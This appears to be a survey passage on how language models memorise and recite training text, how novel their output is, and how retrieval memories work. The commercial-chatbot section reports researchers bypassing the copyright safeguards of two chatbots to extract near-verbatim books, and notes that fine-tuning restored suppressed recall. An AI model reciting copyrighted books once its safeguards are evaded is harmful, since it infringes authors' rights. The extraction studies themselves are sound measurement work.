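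To remedy this, the researchers forced a division during training by letting the repeated stories change only one group of neurons and all other text change only the rest. This model predicted new stories worse than a normally trained one, partly because its general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Removing the memorisation neurons made it worse still, because the other neurons had learned with them active and come to rely on them.

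The method that worked is less strict. In each layer, 70% of the feed-forward neurons process every text, so they can still learn from all of the texts. The rest are "memorisation sinks", and each text activates its own fixed subset of them.

Sequence-specific detail then collects in the sinks without anyone labelling it. Both the shared neurons and a story's sinks start to learn its exact wording, but training on other texts keeps disturbing what the shared neurons have learned and rarely affects that particular combination of sinks. Once the sinks help the model predict the story well, the error is small, so training does little more to store the story in the shared neurons, and their traces of it fade.

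In the children's-story experiment, switching off the sinks raised the model's loss on the repeated stories to about two-thirds of the level for a model that had not memorised them. With the sinks off, the model still predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained model. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained mostly on web text, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. So a good deal of memorisation remained in the shared neurons. The method has to recognise each repeat as the same text. It still worked when 10% of the repeats were misidentified, but did much worse at 50%.

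*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) extended the method to about 6 million Wikipedia articles in a model with 1 billion weights. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. Two articles shared about one sink on average. Each sink served some 75,000 articles, so an article was marked by its combination of sinks rather than by any single one.

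On fill-in-the-blank questions, the model lost most of the facts found only in a target article when that article's sinks were switched off and replaced with those of the most similar article, but it kept facts that several articles shared. A model retrained without the target articles behaved in nearly the same way. Two standard methods for making a trained model forget an article damaged the article's own facts and related facts at about the same rate.

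The model matched an ordinary transformer on general language tests, so the division did not reduce any measured ability. But recall now requires the program to choose the right sinks before the model can use an article's details. This is close to looking something up in a separate store, except that the sinks are weights inside the network rather than an added memory module.

### Separate components in shared weights

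Some of the disagreement about where recall sits arises because researchers ask different questions. Zeroing weights shows which ones recall needs, while measuring how each weight changed during training shows where learning took place. Merullo and colleagues did not identify a layer or head that holds the memories. Each of their components is a pattern spread over a whole weight matrix, so a single weight can belong both to components they kept and to components they removed. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, the research company Goodfire's own account of the work, describes this as a signature of memorisation that does not depend on its location. The Rules-and-Facts model likewise stores the rule and the facts in different components of one list of weights.

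The evidence for a distinct part of the network that handles recall is strongest for arbitrary material, such as random labels, random strings and facts that occur in a single article. It is weaker for ordinary prose, because the network uses its general knowledge of the language to produce most of the words in a passage it recites. Removing the details specific to a passage can stop the recitation, but no separate component contains the whole passage. Even the sinks, which were designed to collect such details, left some of them in the shared neurons.

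Gradient descent trained all of these models. In an ordinary model, it produced the low-curvature components without anyone designing them. With the sinks, it produced a clearer division after researchers changed which neurons each text used but kept the same learning rule.

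## How much text released models can recite

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models or from texts that researchers planted. The models that people download or chat with are larger, and copyright disputes have made it important to know what they can recite. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. In November 2025 a Munich court held that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its output. An English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion.

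### Measuring recitation

The usual test for released models works like the 32-token test on Pythia, but gives the model 50 tokens of a training text and checks whether it produces the next 50. Fifty tokens are about 38 words, so a match is unlikely to happen by chance unless the passage is predictable boilerplate.

This test gives only a yes or a no, but a model that samples tokens at random may produce the passage on one run and not on the next. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated the probability that a model would produce all 50 tokens exactly. They multiplied the probabilities it gave to each correct token, given the opening and the correct tokens before it. One run of the model over the passage gives all of these probabilities without generating any text.

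The product shrinks quickly, so at 0.9 per token the whole passage has a probability of about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%, meaning the model would produce it at least once in a thousand tries on average. Even this threshold requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. As a check, they ran Llama models on a novel published in 2025, after the models' training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every passage had a probability more than a trillion times smaller than the threshold.

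Exact matching still misses some recall. In *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues give the example of a sentence about "careless people" from *The Great Gatsby*. The most likely continuation from a Llama model with 13 billion weights has a probability of 14.8%, but it ends in an ellipsis where the novel has a full stop. The exact text has a probability of 14.3%, and a third version, two small edits away from the original, has 6.7%. The model therefore recites the sentence exactly or almost exactly in more than a third of tries, but fails the usual test because its most likely continuation is not an exact match. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the research behind that example, reports that a 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 model could produce 1.42% of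 Wikipedia passages exactly and 2.57% when near matches counted.

Recall of a whole book needs a different score. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a program that finds runs of words that appear in the same order in the model's output and the book. It joins runs separated by at most two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards any result shorter than 100 words. Near-verbatim recall is the number of matching words left, divided by the number of words in the book. A passage that the model repeats counts once, and a passage out of order may not count at all, so the score tends to be too low.

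### Open models and 200 books

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several of the models had trained on. They picked half the books at random, and the rest included popular titles, obscure titles, and works by writers who were suing Meta. The researchers moved the 100-token test along each book ten characters at a time, which meant about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's coverage is the share of its text that falls inside at least one extractable continuation.

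Most of the models could recite almost nothing from most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights. It could produce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but its coverage varied widely between books. Coverage was 96.3% for the first Harry Potter novel, effectively complete for George Orwell's *1984*, and below 0.4% for *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. The table shows how much of two of these books each model could produce at stricter thresholds.

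| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | First Harry Potter novel | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | First Harry Potter novel | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | First Harry Potter novel | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
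| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Models of similar size can recite very different amounts of the same book. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49% of *The Alchemist*, against 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Newer Llama models also usually recited more of a given book than older ones of similar size.

High coverage doesn't prove that a model can recite a book from start to finish, because each test supplies 50 correct tokens. Cooper and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B and the Harry Potter novel, giving the model only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first few tokens of the first chapter. The model then wrote 50 tokens at a time by beam search, which follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Its context held only the latest 3,000 tokens, so it was soon working entirely from its own output. The only help was a new chapter heading whenever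 the model tried to stop at the end of a chapter.

It reproduced the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 means identical. The book has roughly 80,000 words, more than twice as many as the play in the earlier examples. So a released model can do the kind of long recitation that the arithmetic made look so demanding, though Cooper and colleagues describe this as an extreme case.

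### Commercial chatbots

Chatbots are harder to test because their developers train them to answer requests rather than continue text, and usually add safeguards against reciting copyrighted books. Ahmed and colleagues tested four chatbots in August and September 2025. They gave each one a sentence or two from the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book's text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

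| Model | Safeguards bypassed | Near-verbatim recall | Longest near-verbatim stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words |

Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books that are still in copyright, and most attempts yielded 10% or less. No model got past the opening test with one of the eleven, *The Duchess War*. Even a low score can be a lot of text. Grok 3's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words.

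The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, so the scores are probably higher than they would be for typical books. They also used different settings for each chatbot, so the table is not a ranking.

Newer models have since replaced all four, but the later tests are less demanding. Nikolić's 2026 study of famous texts included 21 closed models but scored only their prediction of the next token. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of the words of well-known riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word, and GPT-5.4 completed between 27% and 30%. Qwen3.5 completed only one, though it closely paraphrased many others. These results show that newer models can still recite text, but a riddle is far shorter than a chapter, so they are little evidence about whole books.

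### Which texts models recite

Experiments with planted texts showed that a model recites text it has seen often and has the capacity to store. In ordinary training data, the texts with many copies are mostly famous. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) found that the most duplicated literary sentences are opening lines, quotations and verses, and that the same lines are common in different training datasets.

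This explains some odd patterns in Cooper and colleagues' results. The seven largest models they tested had all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which both contain quotations found all over the web. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could recite only four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. All four were famous passages that Coates quotes, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

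Models also reproduce more text from popular books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much text models from three companies could reproduce from 81 books. The amount rose with a book's number of ratings on Goodreads, with a correlation of 0.70. The three models had largely memorised the same words, which suggests that the training text matters more than the network's design.

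Models seem to recite famous books more readily mainly because the training data contains more copies of the text. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books into training data in controlled numbers, their 1-billion-weight model memorised the two kinds about equally, and an 8-billion-weight model favoured the popular ones only slightly. The copies can be whole books as well as quotations. Liu and colleagues searched two huge web collections and found no exact match for about 90% of the recited passages longer than 150 words. Nearly all of the 81 books were in pirated libraries, so the models had probably trained on complete copies.

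### Why a failed test proves little

A model may fail to recite a passage because the prompt is too short. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. But some stretches of Coates's book stayed below the threshold at every prompt length, as one would expect if the model had not stored them.

A model can also score low because it refuses to continue. GPT-4.1 scored only 4.0% on Harry Potter because it stopped at the end of the first chapter. When Ahmed and colleagues restarted it from the opening of each chapter, they recovered more text. Training as a chatbot can also suppress recall without removing it. Liu and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 3.1 405B recited far less than the version before chat training, but that further training brought most of the recall back.

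Estimates of memorization also depend on the measure. One of Wei and colleagues' models had a reliably lower loss on Wikipedia passages it had seen four times than on unseen passages, but an exact-match test detected no difference until the model had seen the passages 16 times.

A successful test can overstate how much a model has memorized, especially with formulaic text, which a model may complete correctly without having memorized it. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-weight OLMo-3 model completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost exactly, while a reference model completed 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were completed by the first model but not by the reference model. This problem nearly disappears for long passages of a novel, because a model is very unlikely to produce a thousand words of Orwell by guessing.

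### How a recitation drifts

The mistakes in a recitation are better evidence of how the model produces it than the correct words are. When Llama recited Harry Potter, most of the differences from the book were in spacing, capital letters and the marking of italics. Very occasionally the model skipped a one-line paragraph, then continued correctly.

These models can return to a memorised text after a wrong word, which earlier work on associative memory had left open for models that write from left to right. In one 141-word stretch of Claude's *Frankenstein*, six exact runs are separated by small slips, and after each slip the model went back to Mary Shelley's wording. In the worked example of the play, a single wrong word ruled the play out. Real networks can recover from one, presumably because the rest of the context still points to the same passage.

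Some errors replace the author's phrase with a more common one. In *The Catcher in the Rye*, Holden Caulfield says that an old man can get "a big bang" out of buying a blanket. Grok 3 wrote "kick" instead of "bang", though the surrounding text was faithful to the book. General knowledge of English seems to have outweighed a stored detail at that one word. People's errors with half-learned melodies also shifted towards simpler and more regular patterns.

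A model's output may keep a book's story even when it loses the exact wording. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but its continuation has the same characters in the same scene. In George R. R. Martin's novel, a pale shape moves "through the trees" and the creature has flesh "pale as milk". In GPT-4.1's version, the shape is "slipping between the trunks" and the creature has armour "pale as bone". Ahmed and colleagues saw this in all four chatbots. Most runs followed the book for at least part of the first chapter and then diverged, often keeping its names, themes and events. They judged this by reading samples and did not measure it.

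A recitation can drift from exact text through small substitutions to a new telling of the same scene, and the model writes all of it by the same procedure, one token after another. If the network had a separate store of verbatim text that it either consulted or didn't, a clean break would be more likely. The drift fits better with a network in which stored details adjust its general predictions, strongly for some words and weakly for others. But the drift alone can't rule out separate parts inside the network, because a weak signal from one part could blend with a stronger signal from another.

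### One training for both abilities

Models that recite books also write text that isn't a copy of its source. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), language models wrote research papers from the titles and abstracts of existing ones. Some of the originals were probably in the training data. Outside the abstract, the papers from OpenAI's models shared almost no 13-word sequences with the originals. For the other models, the longest shared sequences were entries in reference lists and a table of statistics. The comparison covered only the paper each model was imitating, so the models could still have copied text from other sources.

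Both abilities come from pre-training, the long first phase of next-token prediction. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the recall was already there before chat training. Llama 3.1 70B is a slightly less clear example because, as Lemley and Cooper point out, it had some further training, though not as a chatbot. Gradient descent on one objective produced one set of weights that can both write ordinary prose and recite a novel. At the rates used earlier for the play, an 80,000-word novel would take up only about 90,000 of Llama 3.1 70B's 70 billion weights.

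## How new is the text that models write

To find out how new a model's text is, researchers have to search its whole training corpus, which outsiders can do only when the developer has published it. They have searched the corpora of a few open models, at first for exact runs of words and more recently for passages with a similar meaning.

### Counting runs of words

The usual measure of how new a text is, n-gram novelty, is the share of its n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that never occur in the training corpus. Suppose the corpus contains only "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog slept on the sofa", and a model writes "the dog sat on the mat". Of the five 2-grams in the model's sentence, only "dog sat" is new, so its 2-gram novelty is 20%.

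| Length of run | Runs in the new sentence | Runs missing from the corpus | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6 | none | 0% |
| 2 words | 5 | "dog sat" | 20% |
| 3 words | 4 | "the dog sat", "dog sat on" | 50% |
| 4 words | 3 | "the dog sat on", "dog sat on the" | 67% |
| 5 words | 2 | both | 100% |

If "dog sat" never appears in the training text, neither does any longer run of words that contains it, so the share of runs that are new rises with their length. In almost any text, nearly 0% of single words and nearly 100% of hundred-word runs are new, so the lengths in between are the most informative.

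Another measure is the length, for each word, of the longest run of words ending there that appears in the corpus. In the example, the lengths are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 4, an average of 2.2. The length drops from 2 to 1 at "sat", where the sentence switches from one source to the other.

Neither number shows copying by itself, since people reuse common phrases too. The useful comparison is with new human writing.

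### Models against human writers

Thomas McCoy and colleagues compared the novelty of model-written and human text in 2021 with a set of analyses called RAVEN, which they published in a journal in 2023. They used small models trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) reports that 2–3% of the two-token runs in those models' output were new, compared with 6% in human text. Longer runs were new more often in the models' output than in human text.

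Merrill and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with the 12-billion-weight Pythia model and its 334 billion tokens of training text. They built an index that reads a text one token at a time and keeps track of the longest match so far, so search time does not grow with the size of the corpus. The model wrote 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each without a prompt, sampling each token from its predicted probabilities.

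Merrill and colleagues used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the training corpus was collected as a fair human comparison. They did not use the documents that the corpus's creators had held back from training, because a quarter of those shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text and 2.4% matched it for their full 1,000 tokens.

| Text | New runs of 2 tokens | New runs of 10 tokens | New runs of 100 tokens | Average longest match | Longest match of all |
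|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later human writing | 5% | 98% | 100% | 4.7 tokens | 66 tokens |
| Pythia 12B | 8% | 93% | 99% | 6.2 tokens | 376 tokens |

Pythia's short runs were new slightly more often than people's, and its runs of more than four tokens were new less often. This is the reverse of McCoy's pattern, and Merrill and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the size of the models and their training data. Within the Pythia family, the average longest match rose from 4.2 tokens in the smallest model to 6.2 in the largest. The models with up to 410 million weights had shorter matches than human writing.

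Much of what the largest model copied was boilerplate. One 64-token run came from a software licence that appears 45,000 times in the corpus, and another, a list of Linux program files, appears 213,000 times. The model's higher share of new pairs isn't evidence of inventiveness, because garbled text produces new pairs too.

The amount of copying also depends on how the program picks tokens. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most probable ones. When Merrill and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5 without changing the model's weights, the share of new ten-token runs fell from 93% to 71%.

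Their explanation is that the model gives extra probability to continuations it has seen. For runs longer than ten tokens, its loss on the last token was about half as large when the whole run had occurred in training as when only the tokens before the last had. Some of that difference may arise because runs that occur in the corpus are easier to predict for other reasons. Ordinary sampling still leaves plenty of probability for other words, but a low temperature removes much of it.

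However, language models also seem to assign high probability to some sequences that do not appear verbatim in their training data. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* found no exact match in the training data for about 60% of the six-token runs in which the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model gave every token a probability of at least 0.9. The share ranged from 33% for text about drugs to 75% for nuclear physics. The true figure is probably lower, because the search tool divided text into tokens differently from the model and may have missed some matches. About a fifth of the runs repeated part of the prompt.

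### Searching by meaning

Word matching misses paraphrase. If a model copies a page but changes every fifth word, no run of five words matches the original, so a test that looks for five-word matches counts the page as new.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, searched by meaning instead. They tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models with public training text, in versions with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights. They divided the entire training corpus into 512-token passages and used an embedding model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings got similar lists. For each text a model wrote, they found the 100 closest passages. They then cut the text into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens, used a more precise program to compare each piece with those passages, and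 kept the highest similarity.

A raw similarity score means little, because even new writing has close matches if it is short or on a common subject. Davydov and colleagues therefore divided each score by the typical score of new human writing of the same kind and length. A result of 1 means the model's text is as close to the corpus as that human writing typically is, and a higher result means it is less novel.

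When the models continued the first 1,000 tokens of Reddit posts and scientific papers that were not in their training data, SmolLM scored about 1, and SmolLM2's text was slightly less novel than people's. When they had no prompt or only a neutral instruction such as "Generate a text", both families stayed closer to their training data.

A likely reason is that a model with no prompt draws on whatever was common in training, while a model given 1,000 tokens of a new paper has to continue a subject and an argument that the training data may not contain. In Merrill and colleagues' tests, longer prompts slightly lengthened the copied runs, but those prompts came from the training text itself. So novelty depends on both whether there is a prompt and where it comes from.

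Text that the models wrote without a prompt became more novel as the pieces got longer, with a few exceptions. Davydov and colleagues still conclude that the models reuse their training data over much longer stretches than word matching had shown. But a high similarity score shows only that the corpus already contained something close to the content, which the model may have learned from many sources rather than rewritten from one. Two people's explanations of photosynthesis would score as similar over 500 tokens even if neither had read the other's.

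### Novel and correct

A nonsensical answer is novel by any of these measures, so Davydov and colleagues also scored the correct answers on their own, for three kinds of task. Solutions to school maths problems were closest to the corpus, since there are few ways to set out a short calculation. Rewritten passages and answers to general questions were more novel.

This result shows why the novelty of a model's wording is a poor measure of generalisation. A model that solves a sum it has never seen may write "so she has 12 apples left", which consists entirely of common phrases.

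Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, made the correct answers more novel, most clearly in SmolLM2. Davydov and colleagues infer that this training changes how a model composes its answers, not just their style. In their example, when asked what happens if you swallow gum, SmolLM2 without instruction tuning answered that it is not harmful, and scored 4.88. The tuned version warned that gum can block the digestive system, and scored 0.51.

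The example is a poor one because the reference answer says that gum passes through the digestive system, and the more novel answer nearly contradicts this, yet the test counted it as correct. The search also covered only the pre-training corpus, so anything the model learned from the instruction examples would count as new. Some comparisons also rest on little data, since no version of the first SmolLM family solved more than 63 of the maths problems.

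Fiction can't be judged by whether it is correct. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read short passages closely and rate individual phrases. Half of the passages came from fiction in the *New Yorker*, and language models wrote the rest. A phrase counted as creative if it made sense on its own, fitted its context and struck the reader as original. They compared the 8,618 ratings with a score for how rare each phrase's word sequences were in the OLMo models' training data.

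Rarer phrases were more likely to be creative, with each standard deviation of rarity roughly doubling the odds. But the writers rated only about 9% of the rarest quarter of phrases as creative. That figure makes the measure look worse than it is, because they found only 7% of all the phrases original. Overlooking creative phrases with ordinary wording is the more serious problem. A quarter of the creative phrases were more ordinary than average in their wording, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a human author wrote about a failing relationship.

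Saakyan and colleagues also found that rarer phrases were less likely to fit their context in the two OLMo models' passages, but not in the human passages. The frontier models also produced rare phrases that didn't fit, such as GPT-5's description of a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs". The odds of producing a creative phrase were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for human authors, though each model wrote only five passages, and newer models may do better.

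### Where frequency matters

Another way to look for memorization in new text is to test whether a model's choices follow the counts in its training data, as GPT-J's preference for "pepulativeness" did. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues did this for the Pythia models across whole tasks. They counted how often a phrase from a question and a related phrase from its answer occurred together in the corpus, then tested how closely the models' probabilities followed those counts.

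The link between models' probabilities and counts in the training data was strongest for factual questions. Larger models did better at factual questions, translation and reasoning, but their probabilities followed the counts more closely only on factual questions. In translation and reasoning, their output became more novel. This agrees with Merullo and colleagues' finding that removing the weight components used by few texts hurt recall of facts but left logical reasoning intact. A fact such as a person's birthplace can't be worked out from other facts, so a model has to follow its training data to answer well.

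### Results that nobody had

Any corpus search can miss a source that a model copied from. But a model can't have copied a result that no one knew, and AI models have produced several such results since the summer of 2026.

The clearest example comes from the mathematics of transformations of spaces. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in an ordinary space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation that uses complex numbers maps some line into itself. Such a line is an invariant subspace, which mathematicians can use to break a complicated transformation into simpler pieces. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. For decades, mathematicians wanted to know whether every linear transformation of a Hilbert space that stretches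 lengths by no more than some fixed factor must map a smaller closed subspace, other than the single point zero, into itself.

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a proof that the answer is no. An internal Claude model constructed a transformation that has no such subspace, and the company's researchers checked the argument and improved its presentation. The release included a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of that version, which passed three separate proof checkers. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement matched the question mathematicians had been asking. When they deleted the condition that the subspace be closed, which makes the statement false, the check failed, as it should.

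The model could not have recited this proof, though parts of it had precedents. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built transformations without invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles. A model trained on mathematical papers had probably seen such constructions. But for Hilbert spaces, the literature if anything suggested the opposite. *On the Invariant Subspace Problem in Hilbert Spaces* (Enflo, 2023) claimed to prove that every such transformation has an invariant subspace, as did another preprint that year. A model that repeated the answers in its training data would have been more likely to give that answer.

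Language models contributed to other new results in 2026. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Fable 5 model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known old problem in algebraic geometry. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two open problems* (2026) describes a calculation about black holes that physicists had set up more than 20 years earlier and never completed. Anthropic also reports a result on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. It says that Claude's first responses were sceptical of its own finding, possibly because its training text stressed how hard open problems are, and that Claude reached the result after some encouraging prompts.

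These proofs show that a network can produce a long, exact sequence that is both new and correct, though people chose the problems, prompted the models and checked the results. The models also had training beyond next-token prediction, so the proofs don't show that predicting text alone would be enough.

### Is novelty only recombined memory?

The n-gram counts alone don't refute the "stochastic parrots" view, named after a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, because a defender can accept that nearly every sentence is new. In its strongest form, the view allows that the stored pieces can include sentence frames and worked examples as well as phrases. It holds that the model joins pieces because they often went together in training, not because of what they mean. On this view, the output looks original because the model has stored too many pieces for any reader to recognise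 them.

If this is right, a model's text should contain longer familiar runs than a person's. The model should also make errors most often where pieces join, follow the frequencies in the training data, and fail when no suitable pieces exist.

Some of the evidence supports the defender's view. Pythia's matches were longer than people's, though by only 1.5 tokens on average. The OLMo models' rare phrases tended to clash with their surroundings, as one would expect if the models joined pieces without regard to meaning. Factual answers closely follow training frequency.

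The other evidence is harder to explain as recall of stored text. Pythia assigned near-certain probability to many six-token sequences that it had not seen in training, so it did not need a stored sequence to predict the next word confidently. As models grew, their translation and reasoning became less closely tied to how often text appeared in the training data. Models passed some tests on held-out combinations and failed others, depending on how varied their training data was, though in both cases they had only shorter pieces to work from.

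New proofs are the hardest evidence to explain as copied pieces joined together, because one bad join makes a proof wrong. If a proof had 1,000 joins, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole proof would be right about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts.

If a model keeps trying steps until a proof checker accepts one, that could explain why each step in its proof is valid, even if it joins steps carelessly. It would not explain why the chain of steps arrives at the theorem. Nearly all valid steps don't help to prove the theorem, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. The model must therefore favour the promising steps in a problem that nobody had solved, which means that it performs well on a case outside its training data.

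Models probably store something like abstract outlines, such as "the NOUN VERB the NOUN" or a strategy for constructing a counterexample, and fill them in. This doesn't support the view that they only recombine stored pieces, because an outline with open slots is a rule. A network that has learned the sentence frame from a million examples and can fill it in 500 million ways has generalised, in the ordinary sense of the word. People also write by filling in familiar patterns, and mathematicians reuse each other's methods.

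No measure of a finished text can separate recombination from generalisation either, because a novel combination is by definition made of old parts. A program that knows only which words follow which in the earlier two-sentence corpus could write "the dog slept on the mat", because every pair of words in that sentence occurs in the corpus. A person who understands English could write the same sentence, with the same n-gram counts and the same distance in meaning from the corpus. The difference shows in what else each would write. The program would also produce "the cat sat on the cat sat on the dog", since its list of pairs allows that too.

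Many outputs and a standard of correctness are therefore needed to distinguish a system that only joins familiar pairs from one that has learned what the pairs have in common. The first is right only when the familiar continuation is correct, so its accuracy falls as the familiar and correct continuations differ more often. The second stays accurate in more of those cases. Language models fall at different points between the two depending on the task, so the remaining disagreement is about how large and how abstract the stored pieces are in each case. When a model gives a birthplace, the stored piece is the fact itself, but when it writes a proof, the piece may be only a method.

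## Systems built with a separate memory

A plain network stores its facts and its methods in the same weights. Some engineers have given networks a separate memory for facts, and their results offer another test of whether recall and generalisation interfere with each other. If they do, a network that uses a separate memory for exact recall should do better at everything else than a plain network. The comparison is fair only if the plain network has as many weights and does as much computation, since more of either usually helps.

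### Writing the text down

The simplest memory is a list of everything the network has read. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added such a list, called a datastore, to a transformer with 247 million weights that had already trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia. They ran the network once more over the same text. At each position they saved the network's internal activity, 1,024 numbers representing the text so far, together with the word that came next. This stores the text in a single pass without changing any weights, so it is a different learning procedure from gradient descent.

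To predict the next word of a new text, the system compares the network's current activity with the saved lists and finds the 1,024 nearest. Each neighbour votes for the word that followed it, with a strength of e⁻ᵈ, where d is the squared distance. The votes, divided by their total, give the memory's probabilities. The system then blends these with the network's own:

p = λ × p(memory) + (1 − λ) × p(network).

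Suppose the memory finds only three neighbours, at distances 1, 2 and 4, followed by "development", "game" and "development". Their votes are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, so the memory gives "development" 0.74 and "game" 0.26. If the network gives "development" 0.10 and "game" 0.20, and λ is 0.25, the blend gives "development" 0.26 and "game" 0.22. The network alone ranked "game" higher, but the blend ranks "development" higher. This system works like the half-and-half model of the million sentences, except that the memory gets a quarter of the weight and the network three-quarters.

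The datastore cut the network's uncertainty about the next word of new Wikipedia text from the equivalent of 18.7 equally likely options to 16.1. It helped most with names, facts and near-repeats of training sentences.

A fixed blend is poorly suited to recitation, though. If the memory gives the right word a probability of 1 and the network gives it 0.5, the blend gives it only 0.63, so sampling words from the blend would produce an error within a few words. Greedy decoding would do better, because it would choose the right word unless the network gave another word a probability more than 33 percentage points higher. Khandelwal and colleagues measured prediction and did not test recitation.

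Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether the network's weights could replace the datastore. They trained the same network without its usual regularisation until it predicted every word of the training text. On new text, its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely words it is choosing between) was 28.6, against 18.0 for the normal network. Blending the two networks' predictions lowered the normal network's perplexity by only 0.1, while adding the datastore lowered it by 1.9. Khandelwal and colleagues suspect that memorising the whole training text makes the network worse at recognising similar contexts.

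This is good evidence that exact recall can make a network generalise worse, but the amount of text to memorise was extreme. At 3.6 bits per weight, storing all 103 million words would take about half of the network's capacity.

In another experiment, a network trained on 100 million tokens and given a datastore of 3 billion tokens did better than the same network trained on all 3 billion (13.7 options against 15.2). The comparison gives the datastore an advantage, because the network's 247 million weights could hold less than a tenth of the 3 billion tokens.

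*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of the gain from adding a memory by combining two of the network's internal representations of the context, without looking anything up. It also found that an approximate search for neighbours generalised better than an exact one.

Lower uncertainty also did not make models better at answering questions. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added datastores to three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. With a datastore of Wikipedia and other general text, Llama 2's uncertainty on Wikipedia fell from 10.6 options to 9.7. Its score on questions that combine two facts stayed at about 23%, and its score on school maths fell from 14.8% to 12.1%. A datastore of maths textbooks also lowered the maths score, to 13.5%.

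To answer one question, the model had to name an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. The search found actors from *Stargate*, because each lookup matches one context and doesn't combine two. Even when Geng and colleagues made sure the right answer was among the neighbours, Llama 3 answered only 50% of the two-fact questions correctly, up from 25%. The other neighbours could still outweigh the right answer, and the memory had at most 30% of the weight in the blend.

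### Learning to use the written text

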